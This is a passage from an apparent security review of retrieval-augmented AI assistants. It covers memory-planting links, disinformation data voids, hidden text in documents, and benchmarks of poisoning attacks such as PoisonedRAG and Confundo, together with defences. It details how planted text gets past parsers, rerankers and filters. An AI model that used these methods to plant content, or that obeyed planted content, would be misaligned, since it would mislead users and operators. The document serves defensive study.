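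A search that starts from known phrases mainly finds the kinds of injection its designers expected. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task, but many of their search phrases came from such attacks, which partly explains the figure. They say they may have missed instructions in other languages, in images, or in unfamiliar or disguised wording, and they describe their count as a lower bound. A polite sentence that reads like part of an article would probably escape both their scan and Google's, so the low sophistication Google found is partly a result of searching for unsophisticated text.

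### Attempts to plant preferences in memory

Outsiders can write to an assistant's memory indirectly by getting the model to save something, even though they have no account there.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant marketing instructions in the memory of AI assistants. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified about 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. The links often sat behind buttons offering an AI summary of a web page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, telling it to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or favour it in future. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons are available.

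The assistant receives text sent by this route as the user's own message. A defence that screens only outside content would therefore miss words it might catch on a web page.

The finding is good evidence of intent but much weaker evidence of harm, because Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the preference, or whether later recommendations changed. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that its researchers could no longer reproduce several earlier behaviours in Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who spends millions on a supplier the assistant had learned to favour is invented.

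Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that a planted instruction could survive in saved notes and take effect in a later session. Such a note is hard to spot because it doesn't show where it came from, so a saved claim that a company is reliable looks the same as a preference the user expressed. If the application also stored the link or page that prompted each note, a user who opened the list could see which ones came from outside sources.

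Microsoft adds that an assistant told to trust a whole website may also trust comments that strangers post there. A company that plants such a preference for marketing could therefore make its own comment section more useful to an attacker.

### False content without instructions

A planted text can make a false claim without giving the model any instructions, and filters that look for instructions will let it through. The most public dispute about such text concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The network produced an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its main English sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argues that the network's intended readers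 are AI systems.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of the 450 responses and refuted it in 48%. In 56 responses they linked to Pravda articles containing false claims. NewsGuard counted a repeated claim as misinformation even when the chatbot urged caution, and it didn't publish separate results for the neutral questions, so the 34% is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would get misinformation.

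*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller test with more varied questions. Working from Manchester and Bern, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one to allow for random variation, and collected 416 responses. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the responses that cited a Pravda site warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation. But among those that cited one without endorsing the claim, about a third presented the site as one side of conflicting reports.

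All 34 citations of Pravda came from narrow questions about details that hardly anyone else had covered. Three of the 13 questions concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had already examined, and none of the 96 responses to these cited Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues found little sign of successful "grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web to influence what models learn or find, and conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they lacked better sources, a situation called a data void.

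That explanation fits the way retrieval works. A search returns its k best matches even when all of them are poor, so a false article faces little competition on a subject that reliable publications have ignored. But a data void and deliberate manipulation can occur together, since a publisher that floods the web will fill many voids whether or not it aims at them. Alyukov and colleagues think a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure topics, which Pravda doesn't, but they can't rule one out. In their study, Gemini never cited Pravda but gave about two-thirds of the responses that supported a false claim, which suggests that citing the network and repeating its claims are partly separate problems.

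Later tests show how strongly the choice of questions affects the result. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which tracks disinformation sites, picked topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers, though many of those answers named the source or added a caveat. By GDI's figures, Claude presented the claim as true in roughly 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in 34%.

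*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 6,000 questions and nearly 90,000 responses from five models. The answers matched Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. This is the best evidence on everyday use, and it is reassuring. GDI's result shows how much worse the answers can get on subjects that only one side has written about.

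A company's knowledge base can have data voids too. If only one forum thread discusses an error code on an old router, the thread's author supplies everything the assistant can retrieve about that code, and may be wrong without meaning any harm. The router company could look for questions answered only on the forum and write its own wiki pages for the important ones.

Blocking known bad sites may do little to keep their claims out of an assistant's answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But 10 of the 34 answers agreed with the false claim with the list, compared with 13 without it, and the sample is too small to show a difference. The claims can reach the assistant through other sources because Pravda mostly republishes material available elsewhere. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia,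 LLMs, and X* (2025), from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports that Wikipedia contributors cited Pravda sites as sources. An assistant that excludes the network but reads Wikipedia could still pick up its claims there.

### Sources that change after approval

A source's owner and text can both change after an operator approves it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in the data used to train models. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images later. In the meantime some of the domains expire, and anyone can buy them and put up different images. The researchers estimated that in 2022 an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in either of two well-known datasets for $60.

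The second attack relied on editing Wikipedia articles at the right time. Wikipedia periodically publishes a snapshot of its articles, which dataset builders copy. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will capture an article can change the article just beforehand. An editor may undo the change within minutes, but the false version stays in the snapshot.

Retrieval applications face both risks. Suppose the router company approves a modem manufacturer's support site, the manufacturer goes out of business, and a stranger buys the domain. The domain is still on the approved list, so the assistant will read whatever the new owner publishes. If the company ingests a forum every night at 2:00, an attacker can time a post just as they could time an edit before a Wikipedia snapshot. A post made at 1:55 is ingested before a moderator is awake, and even if a moderator deletes it in the morning,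 the copy may stay searchable until the next run.

Delaying ingestion is an easy way to protect against the second problem. If the company ingests only posts that have gone unedited for at least a day, moderators have time to remove the bad ones first. However, the assistant won't know about a fault that customers began reporting this morning.

Changes of ownership need a different check. For texts that should rarely change, such as manuals and signed contracts, the company can store a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, and hold back any file whose code no longer matches until someone has looked at it. This is useless for forums and news sites, which are searched because their text is new. For those, the company can periodically check who owns the domain and give each approval an expiry date, which is a reason to record the owner and the expiry date in the security review's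 register of sources.

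## Ingestion: from source file to stored chunk

Once the router company has approved a source, ingestion converts each of its documents several times, and most of these conversions discard something. The resulting chunk may contain sentences that nobody saw on the page, or lack the notice that the document is out of date. The search and the model work only from chunks, so neither can recover what ingestion left out.

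The table lists the nine steps a document goes through. A connector is the program that signs in to a source, such as a mailbox or shared folder, and copies items from it.

| Step | What the operator trusts | What can get lost | What a reviewer should ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting | The connector's account and everyone who holds its key | Whom the source allows to read each item | Each account's rights and the date its key expires |
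| Fetching | The server, to send the program what it sends a person | The file's final address and earlier versions | The stored original, with its fetch time |
| Parsing or character recognition | The parser's reading of the file | Layout, footers, and the difference between visible and hidden text | Sample pages beside their extracted text, for each format |
| Cleaning | The rules that define clutter | Warnings that look like clutter, and signs of tampering | The same text before and after cleaning |
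| Splitting | Each piece to make sense alone | Title, author, date and exceptions | Random chunks, without their documents |
| Labelling | The labels that a file or source supplies | Any fact that has no field | Which labels the file's author could have set |
| Embedding | The embedding model and the company that runs it | Exact wording | Which company receives the text, and which model version processed it |
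| Scheduled refresh | The source's list of changes | Deletions and changes between runs | The log of recent runs, including failures |
| Deletion | The links from each copy to its source | Copies without such a link | A test deletion, followed by searches |

### Connectors and fetching

To copy the contracts folder, the connector needs an account that can open every contract. Anyone who obtains that account's key can read them all without using the assistant. Sharing one account across all connectors is easier to set up, but then a key stolen from the forum connector also gives access to the contracts. The company can limit the damage by giving each connector its own account with read-only access to one source. Write access is especially dangerous because an intruder with a stolen key could edit the source.

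The company should also store each original file with its hash, fetch time and final web address, so that someone can later check what the connector received. A website may serve the connector a different page from the one an employee approved. Many files come from strangers, and a malformed file can exploit a bug in the parser, so the parser should run in a separate process with no network access and none of the connectors' keys.

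### What a person sees and what the parser extracts

A PDF contains instructions for drawing each character, along with separate information that programs use for searching, copying and reading aloud. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) points out that the PDF standard doesn't require the two to agree. Office files have a similar weakness. A spreadsheet stores a number separately from the format that displays it. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) tested seven text extractors on a cell that stored 1,000,000 but displayed $1,000, because its format displayed values in thousands. Six returned 1,000,000.

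Li tested ten widely used extractors by putting unique marker words in different parts of Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and searching the output for them. In 31 kinds of location, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees by default. In 19 of these, an extractor included text that the person couldn't see, and in the other 12, an extractor left out text that the person could see.

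These differences matter even without an attacker. In Li's sample of 2,229 real files, 7% of Word documents contained hidden text, and 71% of presentations had speaker notes, which many extractors include. Footers appeared in 56% of the Word documents, and some common extractors omit them. One of Li's test manuals gave a maximum safe pressure only in the footer. Three current models received the extracted text, and all answered that the manual didn't state a maximum.

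Attackers can exploit the same differences. *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested five popular document loaders, the components that open files and pass their text to a RAG system. Attempts to hide or disguise content in Word, HTML and PDF files succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. The researchers also report high success rates against six complete RAG systems, including NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants. The 74.4% figure combines hidden and disguised content, so it doesn't give the success rate for hidden text alone. It suggests that these loaders offered little protection, but because the researchers constructed the test cases, it doesn't measure how often anyone tries such an attack.

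More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. Liu and Ming built PDFs around 25 differences between the displayed page and the extracted text, then submitted them to seven commercial services. Each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the 25, counting any that worked at least once. In October 2026, Li tested eight chat assistants and coding agents with Office files, which misled them in 64% of 400 trials. That rate is a rough guide because Li used only a few documents for each attack.

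The software that reads the file often matters more than the model. Li's files misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of its trials, but they misled Claude Code, a coding agent that unpacks files and inspects their parts, in only 24%. Liu and Ming found that GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 of their differences through OpenAI's service and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. The router company therefore can't judge this risk from the model's name. It could put harmless marker words in a set of test files, as Li did, and run them through its own parser after every upgrade.

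### Comparing the rendered page with the text

The most direct defence against hidden text is to render each page as an image, run optical character recognition (OCR) on it, and compare the result with the text the parser extracted. If a sentence appears only in the parser's output, a person probably couldn't see it on the page. The comparison works no matter how the sentence was hidden.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents such a tool for PDFs and web pages. To save time, it first searches for passages that resemble instructions to a model, then runs OCR only on the areas around them. On 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false. It also detected the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected. But Murray found most of these by searching the web for phrases common in such instructions, and the tool searches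 for similar phrases, so the result is weak evidence that it would detect unfamiliar wording. The tool would also miss a hidden false statement about refunds, because it doesn't resemble an instruction.

The main drawback is processing time. Murray's tool took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop, and at that rate checking a million papers would take more than two years. Liu and Ming measured over 20 seconds per academic PDF for rendering and OCR, compared with under 0.3 seconds for their own scanner, which inspects only the file's structure.

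Cost may explain why some services seem to protect only short documents. In Liu and Ming's tests, none of the 25 differences affected Gemini's web chat in files of up to 80 pages, but 21 did at 120 pages. The behaviour was consistent with a switch from page images to extracted text, and the user got no warning. A reviewer should ask whether the service skips the comparison above a certain file size, and should test files on both sides of that limit.

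Li's defence, Prism, renders fewer files. It uses the rules of the Office format to work out which text is visible and how numbers appear, which takes about half a millisecond per file. When the rules don't determine the layout, it renders the document in more than one program, which takes about 12 seconds. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and almost all presentations would need rendering. For a million Word documents, rendering would take one machine about 29 days. Prism recovered the visible content in all of Li's attack scenarios and in 28 further test files, but Li created those files too. Li also found that unreadably small text could still get past the rule-based check.

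Any check for hidden text should run before the parser reduces the file to plain text, because plain text doesn't record where the words were or whether anyone could see them. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) describes a detector trained on both the structure and the extracted text of computer-generated PDFs. It correctly classified 95.9% of a test set in which half the files contained hidden instructions and the rest were harmless lookalikes. A detector that used only the extracted text scored perfectly on held-out files but failed further checks for reliance on accidental features of the dataset. The paper doesn't claim that the detector trained on both will work equally well on real documents.

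None of these comparisons can catch a false sentence in ordinary, visible type. For that, the operator needs to know who wrote it.

### Cleaning and splitting

Cleaning removes menus, advertisements and other clutter, and can also remove text hidden from readers. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through web and social media content, includes an optional step that neutralises hidden or off-screen elements while keeping the visible text. Another step removes invisible characters and characters that imitate ordinary letters.

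Cleaning can destroy evidence, though. If the program silently deletes a hidden paragraph, nobody learns that a supplier's page contained one, so the program should log what it removes and keep the original. Removing all markup may also make any remaining instruction more effective, since the models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed planted instructions more often when they received plain text. Someone should also check what the rules treat as clutter, because a line that repeats on every page may be a label such as "Draft" or "Confidential".

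Splitting a document causes a different loss, because both large and small chunks can separate a passage from the information a reader needs to judge it. Mu and colleagues explain that a large chunk can also distract the model from the main point, while a small one can break up the meaning.

Suppose a wiki page of 3,000 tokens opens with a notice that its firmware instructions are obsolete. With chunks of 800 tokens that overlap by 400, the program produces seven chunks, and only the first contains the notice. The overlap doesn't help, because it repeats only the text near each cut. A customer who asks how to reset the router may get an answer from the sixth chunk, which contains clear, relevant instructions but not the notice that they are obsolete. The author's name and the restriction "for staff only" can be lost in the same way.

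### What each chunk must carry

The remedy is to attach the missing information to every chunk as labels. For the sixth chunk of that wiki page, the record might look like this:

| Label | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Document, version and position | Wiki page 412, version 18, tokens 2,000 to 2,800 | Finding the original passage and every related chunk |
| Source and who can write to it | Product wiki, all staff | Applying rules that depend on the source |
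| Author and last editor | Two employee accounts | Asking someone about the text |
| Earlier origin | Forum thread 88 | Showing that an outsider wrote the words |
| Dates | Written, last changed, fetched | Spotting old text and late changes |
| Status | Obsolete | Keeping the chunk out of answers |
| Permissions | Link to the page's current ACL | Checking who may read it |
| Processing | Versions of the parser, cleaning rules and embedding model | Finding all chunks affected by a fault |
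| Hash of the original file | A short code | Detecting changes |

Some of these labels are more reliable than others. The wiki's log can show which account made an edit, but anyone can type a name into the author field of a Word file. The record should therefore keep labels the company's systems observed separate from labels copied from the file. The earlier origin of pasted text is the hardest label to obtain, because only the employee who pasted the text can supply it.

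If the application never checks the stored status label, the obsolete instructions will still reach the model. The company could filter out obsolete chunks before the search, and repeat the page's title and any warnings in the chunk's text. Labels that control access or trust should stay in separate fields that ordinary code checks, because an outsider could write a convincing label inside a document.

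Good records also help identify the cause when something goes wrong. *TrustRAG* (2026) proposes storing provenance for RAG on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are hard to change. It argues that without an audit trail, it is difficult to tell deliberate manipulation from poor data or a limitation of the system.

### Deciding what to admit

An admission control determines whether a text may enter the knowledge base. Xu and colleagues place four defence papers at this stage, but only two address provenance and admission. The other two trace bad answers back to stored passages.

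*D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single knowledge base with several communities of experts, each covering one subject. A member proposes an item together with its sources. The other members compare the item with its sources and vote, and it enters the database if at least 70% of the community approves. The system then stores hashes of the item and its sources on the community's blockchain. Cryptography hides the individual votes and the proposer's identity, while proving that the proposer belongs to the community.

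The design assumes that the members are competent, that most are honest, and that they will take the time to read. Hiding the proposer may reduce bias, as it does in academic peer review, but it also deprives investigators of the proposer's identity if the item turns out to be malicious. An item that the experts were wrong to approve will still pass the hash check, which only detects changes made after approval.

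Andersen and colleagues measured how well language models ranked documents for six questions and how long parts of D-RAG took to run, but they didn't test whether it keeps out poisoned documents. The cryptography for proposing and voting took less than 0.6 seconds with up to 100 members. Reading would take far longer, since the 70 approvals needed in a community of 100 would use almost six hours of expert time if each member spent five minutes on an item. Answering a question took two to five minutes, depending on the number of participating computers, but the researchers ran the computers' work one after another and expect it to be faster in parallel.

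*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a way to score whole sources instead. Data owners keep their own documents, and services that use them send feedback to a shared scoreboard on the Ethereum blockchain. This requires less reading, but a single score for a forum can't distinguish one planted post from thousands of honest ones. The blockchain protects the scoring from tampering but can't guarantee that the feedback is accurate.

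The router company could get most of the benefit without a blockchain, because it already runs the wiki and its log. It could require a second employee to approve changes to refund rules and safety instructions, where a false statement would do the most harm, and let other pages through without approval.

### Why most alerts are false

Nobody can read every document in a large knowledge base, so operators use automatic scanners. Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alerts when malicious documents are rare. Suppose a knowledge base of one million documents contains 20 malicious ones, and a scanner detects 90% of malicious documents but also flags 1% of harmless ones:

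True alerts = 0.90 × 20 = 18

False alerts = 0.01 × 999,980 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 560 is real, and the scanner misses two malicious documents. If an employee needs five minutes per alert, checking them all takes about 835 hours, or 21 working weeks.

A false-alarm rate of 1% isn't unusually bad. Murray's tool had a rate of about 0.09%, but it looks only for hidden passages that resemble known instructions. Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%) when Li used it to check another extractor's output. Liu and Ming's scanner flagged 6.8% of academic PDFs because of how the files encode fonts, and all 30 that the researchers inspected by hand were harmless.

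Given these figures, automatic quarantine is a risky default for an existing collection. It keeps flagged documents out of the search until someone checks them, so about 10,000 legitimate documents would be removed. They might not be spread evenly. If one supplier's software produces unusual PDFs, the scanner could withhold all of its manuals, leaving the assistant unable to answer questions about that supplier's products.

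Quarantine is more practical for new documents. If 2,000 arrive each day, the same scanner raises about 20 false alerts, which one person can check in under two hours. The existing collection needs a different approach, such as ranking sources by risk and starting with those that outsiders can write to. Suppose these sources supply 50,000 of the million documents, including 18 of the 20 malicious ones.

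| | Scan everything | Scan the 50,000 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious documents found | 18 | About 16 |
| Malicious documents missed | 2 | About 4 |
| False alerts | About 10,000 | About 500 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 560 | 1 in 32 |

The company finds about two fewer malicious documents but has 95% fewer false alerts to check. This result depends on the ranking being right. If the malicious documents were spread evenly, the 50,000 would contain only one of them. The ranking should also account for forum text pasted into the wiki.

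A slower second check can reduce the remaining work. Rendering a million files at 20 seconds each would take one machine about 230 days, but rendering only the 10,000 or so flagged files would take less than two and a half days. The second check should use different evidence from the first, because two scanners that read the same extracted text may make the same mistakes. A page comparison can confirm that a file hides something, but it can't detect false claims in the visible text.

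### Refresh and deletion

After the first load, the connector usually checks the source on a schedule for new or changed items. This check may miss deleted documents, which no longer exist at the source, but the connector can find them by periodically comparing the source's full list of documents with its own. It also has to distinguish deletions from temporary outages at the source. Otherwise, it could empty the knowledge base during an outage, or never delete anything because it treats every missing file as an outage. Permission changes at the source can also reach the knowledge base late.

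When the company withdraws a document, copies can survive in several places:

| Copy | Why deletion may miss it | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks and embeddings | Older versions or duplicate uploads have different labels | Delete every version, and search for duplicates |
| Cached search results and answers | The cache sorts them by question | Record which documents each entry used, or clear the cache |
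| Summaries | One summary may draw on many documents | Rebuild the summary from the remaining documents |
| Saved notes and pasted passages | They may have no link to the original | Search for distinctive phrases |
| Conversation logs | Another team or supplier may hold them | Set a time limit for keeping them |
| Backups | Restoring one brings the document back | Keep a separate list of deletions, and repeat them after restoring |

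Summaries are easy to overlook when removing malicious text. If an assistant summarised a month of forum threads and one was malicious, deleting that thread leaves its claim in the summary. The summary may also look more trustworthy than the thread, because the company's own system wrote it. A summary should therefore list its source documents.

Deletion can also conflict with an investigation. If staff erase a malicious document at once, they lose the evidence they need to trace its effects. They can instead remove it from search immediately and keep the original in a restricted store that the assistant can't reach. A customer's request to erase personal data requires a different procedure, because the restricted copy may have to be deleted too. The company needs to know which procedure applies before it deletes anything.

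A reviewer can test the process with a harmless document about an invented product. Once the assistant can answer a question about the product, the reviewer deletes the document at the source, waits for the next scheduled refresh, and asks again in a new conversation. The reviewer should then restore an old backup on a test system and repeat the question.

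## Indexing and ranking: when planted documents change answers

A planted document that gets through ingestion has no effect until someone asks a question it matches. The attack then works only if the search returns the planted text and that text changes the model's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

The retrieval condition depends on rank. If s(q, d) is the score of text d for question q, a planted text p enters the prompt when

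s(q, p) > s(q, d_k)

where d_k is the text that would otherwise have taken the kth and last place. In the earlier refund example, with two places in the prompt, a planted thread would only need to beat the 0.80 of the forum thread in second place. The size of the knowledge base doesn't appear in the formula. A million documents about other subjects offer no protection, because only texts close to the question compete for a place.

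Since a planted text can't change an answer without reaching the prompt, the success rate is a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, given retrieval)

If the search returns a planted text 90% of the time, and the text sways the model in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 45% of the time. Zou and colleagues tested texts designed to meet only one of these two conditions. On Natural Questions, texts designed only to rank highly filled all five places in the prompt, but the model gave the attacker's answer to 3% of the questions. Texts designed only to sway the model never reached the prompt, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 2% of the questions.

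### PoisonedRAG

Most later work starts from PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues posted in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They took 100 factual questions from each of three collections and chose a wrong answer for each question. The collections were Natural Questions, with 2.7 million Wikipedia texts; HotpotQA, with 5.2 million Wikipedia texts and questions that often require facts from more than one article; and MS-MARCO, with 8.8 million web texts. For each question they planted five texts, and the search returned the top five results.

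With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. The attacker could not read the knowledge base, query the model or access the retriever's parameters. Even so, the rate was at least 88% for each of the eight models tested. When the attacker had the retriever's parameters, the rates for PaLM 2 were no higher, at 97%, 94% and 90%.

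The attacker had to be able to write to the knowledge base and know the question in advance. The set-up also favoured the attacker because there were as many planted texts as places in the prompt. On Natural Questions, planted texts took an average of 4.8 of the five places, so the model usually saw little else. The 97% result therefore shows how easily planted text can crowd out other text, but not how a model chooses between conflicting texts.

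*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tests attacks that plant one text per question. On Natural Questions, the search returned the PoisonedRAG text 99% of the time, but four OpenAI models gave the attacker's answer to only 52% to 69% of the questions. With the paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, they gave it to 85% to 97%, even though the search also returned four other texts.

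Planted text doesn't have to be sophisticated. Zou and colleagues also tried five texts that stated the false answer, with nothing added to improve their rank. These changed 69% of the answers on Natural Questions, 57% on MS-MARCO and all of them on HotpotQA. Several customers posting the same mistaken fix on the router company's forum could have a similar effect without meaning any harm.

### When correct texts compete

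Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 published attacks under the same conditions, using GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved texts. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 97% in the original study. They think the drop is probably due to the change of model from PaLM 2, which was no longer available.

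They then expanded each collection with more texts that contained the correct answers, first by a medium amount and then by a large one.

| Collection | PoisonedRAG: original, medium, large | CorruptRAG-AK: original, medium, large |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62%, 11%, 3% | 88%, 50%, 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81%, 20%, 5% | 99%, 47%, 12% |
| MS-MARCO | 81%, 30%, 8% | 96%, 66%, 44% |

The extra texts made both conditions harder to meet. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's share of the five places fell from 96% to 48% with the medium expansion and 19% with the large one. The model also received more correct text to counter whatever planted text remained. CorruptRAG-AK, a variant of CorruptRAG, held only 40% of the places after the medium expansion but succeeded more than four times as often as PoisonedRAG. An operator therefore can't judge how persuasive suspicious documents are by counting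 them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding relevant, correct text provides passive protection. But a company wiki probably resembles the original collections more than the expanded ones. In the original Natural Questions collection, most searches returned only one correct text, and a well-kept wiki has one page per subject because editors merge duplicates. The router company could state its refund rules in several places, but someone would have to update every copy whenever the rules changed, and any copy they missed would compete with the correct ones.

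Retrieving more texts didn't help on the original Natural Questions collection, because the extra results were mostly irrelevant. The attacks were weaker in conversations with several turns, where the system rewrites each question before searching. An attacker who knows what customers tend to ask may still not know what query the application will send.

An attack's success also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues found all ten models they tested vulnerable, although Claude resisted false answers much better than the others. Most poisoning experiments use models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their exact success rates may not apply to a current product. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) put planted documents with harmful technical advice directly into the prompt, and the attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3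 and 14 of 15 with Llama 4.

A model can sometimes reject a false claim about a famous person because it learned the truth in training, but it can't do the same for the router company's refund terms, which it never learned.

### Splitting, keyword search and reranking

Many deployed applications split documents, combine keyword and embedding search, or rerank the results. Each step makes attacks that weren't designed for it less effective, but newer attacks regain some or all of the lost effectiveness.

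Splitting can leave part of a planted text in one chunk and part in another. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies missed this effect because their test documents were too short to need splitting. They built a system that used 128-token chunks and retrieved the top three, and they planted one text per question. On questions about Harry Potter, with Llama 3 8B as the model, the best of four earlier attacks succeeded 54% of the time. When users rephrased the questions, the earlier attacks' success rates fell by another 40–50%.

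The researchers' own attack, also called Confundo, succeeded 88% of the time, and its success rate fell by only 7% when users rephrased their questions. Its texts averaged 31 words, compared with 115 for the best earlier attack, and the researchers trained it to keep working when documents are split into chunks. Larger chunks made some of the earlier attacks more effective. They made Confundo slightly less effective because its short texts were surrounded by more of the other material. An operator therefore can't pick a chunk size that defends against every attack, and may as well choose the one that gives the best answers.

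Thornton tested hybrid search, which combines keyword and embedding scores, on 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site about computer security. Each attack used two planted documents and needed both to appear in the top five results. Both appeared in 19 of 50 attacks with embedding search alone, but in none with hybrid search, whether keywords had 30%, 50% or 70% of the weight. The attack had optimised the documents for embedding search, and they contained too few of the question's words to score well on keywords.

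An attack adapted to target both kinds of search in a hybrid system got both documents into the results in all 25 trials. Thornton counted an attack as an overall success only if its documents also mostly stayed out of the results for unrelated questions, which the adapted attack achieved in 20% to 44% of trials. That is higher than the original attack's overall success rate of 6% against embedding search alone, although Thornton concludes that hybrid search makes attacks significantly harder. The comparison is rough because the adapted attack's documents competed with only 2,000 others.

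Thornton also recommends giving keywords at least half the weight, but the data don't clearly support this. A keyword weight of 30% was enough to stop the original attack, and the adapted attack was most successful when keywords had the most weight. Thornton's study is small, but Hu and colleagues provide some independent evidence that hybrid search isn't a reliable barrier. Every retriever they tried, including a keyword search and an open-source hybrid engine, returned Confundo's texts almost every time.

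Thornton's smallest test examined what an attacker needs to know, using a collection of 156,777 documents from a network security company. Planted texts written for other collections never appeared in the results, but texts prepared with the system's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three scenarios. Three scenarios are too few to estimate a success rate. Still, many embedding models are public, so operators shouldn't assume that attackers lack the right one.

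The evidence for rerankers is stronger. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted five texts for each of 500 questions. The search fetched 100 candidates, and a reranker chose the five that went into the prompt. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B for two rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA.

| Planted text | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
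|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain false text | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| New attack, without access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| New attack, with access to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

A reranker processes the question and a candidate text together, which helps it detect when parts of the text don't belong together. That explains why it weakened the specialised attacks most and plain false text least. A coherent paragraph that answers the question incorrectly is still relevant to the question, and a reranker measures relevance. With a single planted text and access to the reranker, the new attack still succeeded on 58.6% of the questions.

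An off-the-shelf reranker might provide less protection than the one Yang and colleagues used. They trained theirs on 1,000 other questions from the same collection, and they altered every candidate before reranking to remove an advantage that planted texts had. Hu and colleagues found that reranking made little difference, but their reranker only reordered passages that were already going into the prompt, while Yang's could leave a planted text out. A reviewer should therefore ask how many candidates the reranker receives and how many it passes on, because it can't exclude anything if the numbers are equal.

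### Refusals caused by planted text

Planted text can also make the assistant decline to answer, which is an attack on availability. For example, the router company's assistant could tell customers it has no information about refunds even though the correct wiki page is still in the knowledge base.

Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks meant to make the model refuse to answer a known question. On the five original collections, the attacks succeeded on 35% to 100% of the questions. After the medium expansion, no rate exceeded 13%. Extra correct text therefore helped even more against refusals than against false answers, perhaps because one usable passage is enough for the model to answer.

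Another group of attacks aims to block every question that contains a certain phrase, such as a product name, so the attacker doesn't need to know the questions in advance. One of these, AgentPoison, succeeded at least 99% of the time on four of the five original collections and never on the fifth. It assumes the attacker knows what is in the knowledge base and has access to the retriever, which would be more realistic for an insider at the router company than for someone on its forum. Two others, BadRAG and Phantom, performed much worse than in their original papers, and Phantom never succeeded.

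Some defences work well against attacks that cause refusals but poorly against those that cause false answers. InstructRAG has the model reason about the retrieved texts, and AstuteRAG has it reconcile them with its own knowledge. On Natural Questions, they reduced the success rates of the three refusal attacks on known questions from between 59% and 87% to 8% or less. They reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG, which plants false answers, only from 62% to 57% and 58%. This may be because a model can answer from what it learned in training when the planted text offers no alternative answer. If so, these defences would help less with questions about a company's own products.

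Refusals are easy to misread. An assistant should refuse when it lacks information, so staff who see a refusal may assume that a wiki page is missing. The router company could keep a list of questions that the wiki answers and ask the assistant all of them every night. If it starts refusing one, the log of retrieved chunks should show what changed. The same test can detect false answers if someone has recorded the correct ones.

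### Why fluent text gets past filters

A filter can remove suspicious chunks between the search and the prompt. Many filters look for text that is odd in some way, and a common measure of oddity is perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words))

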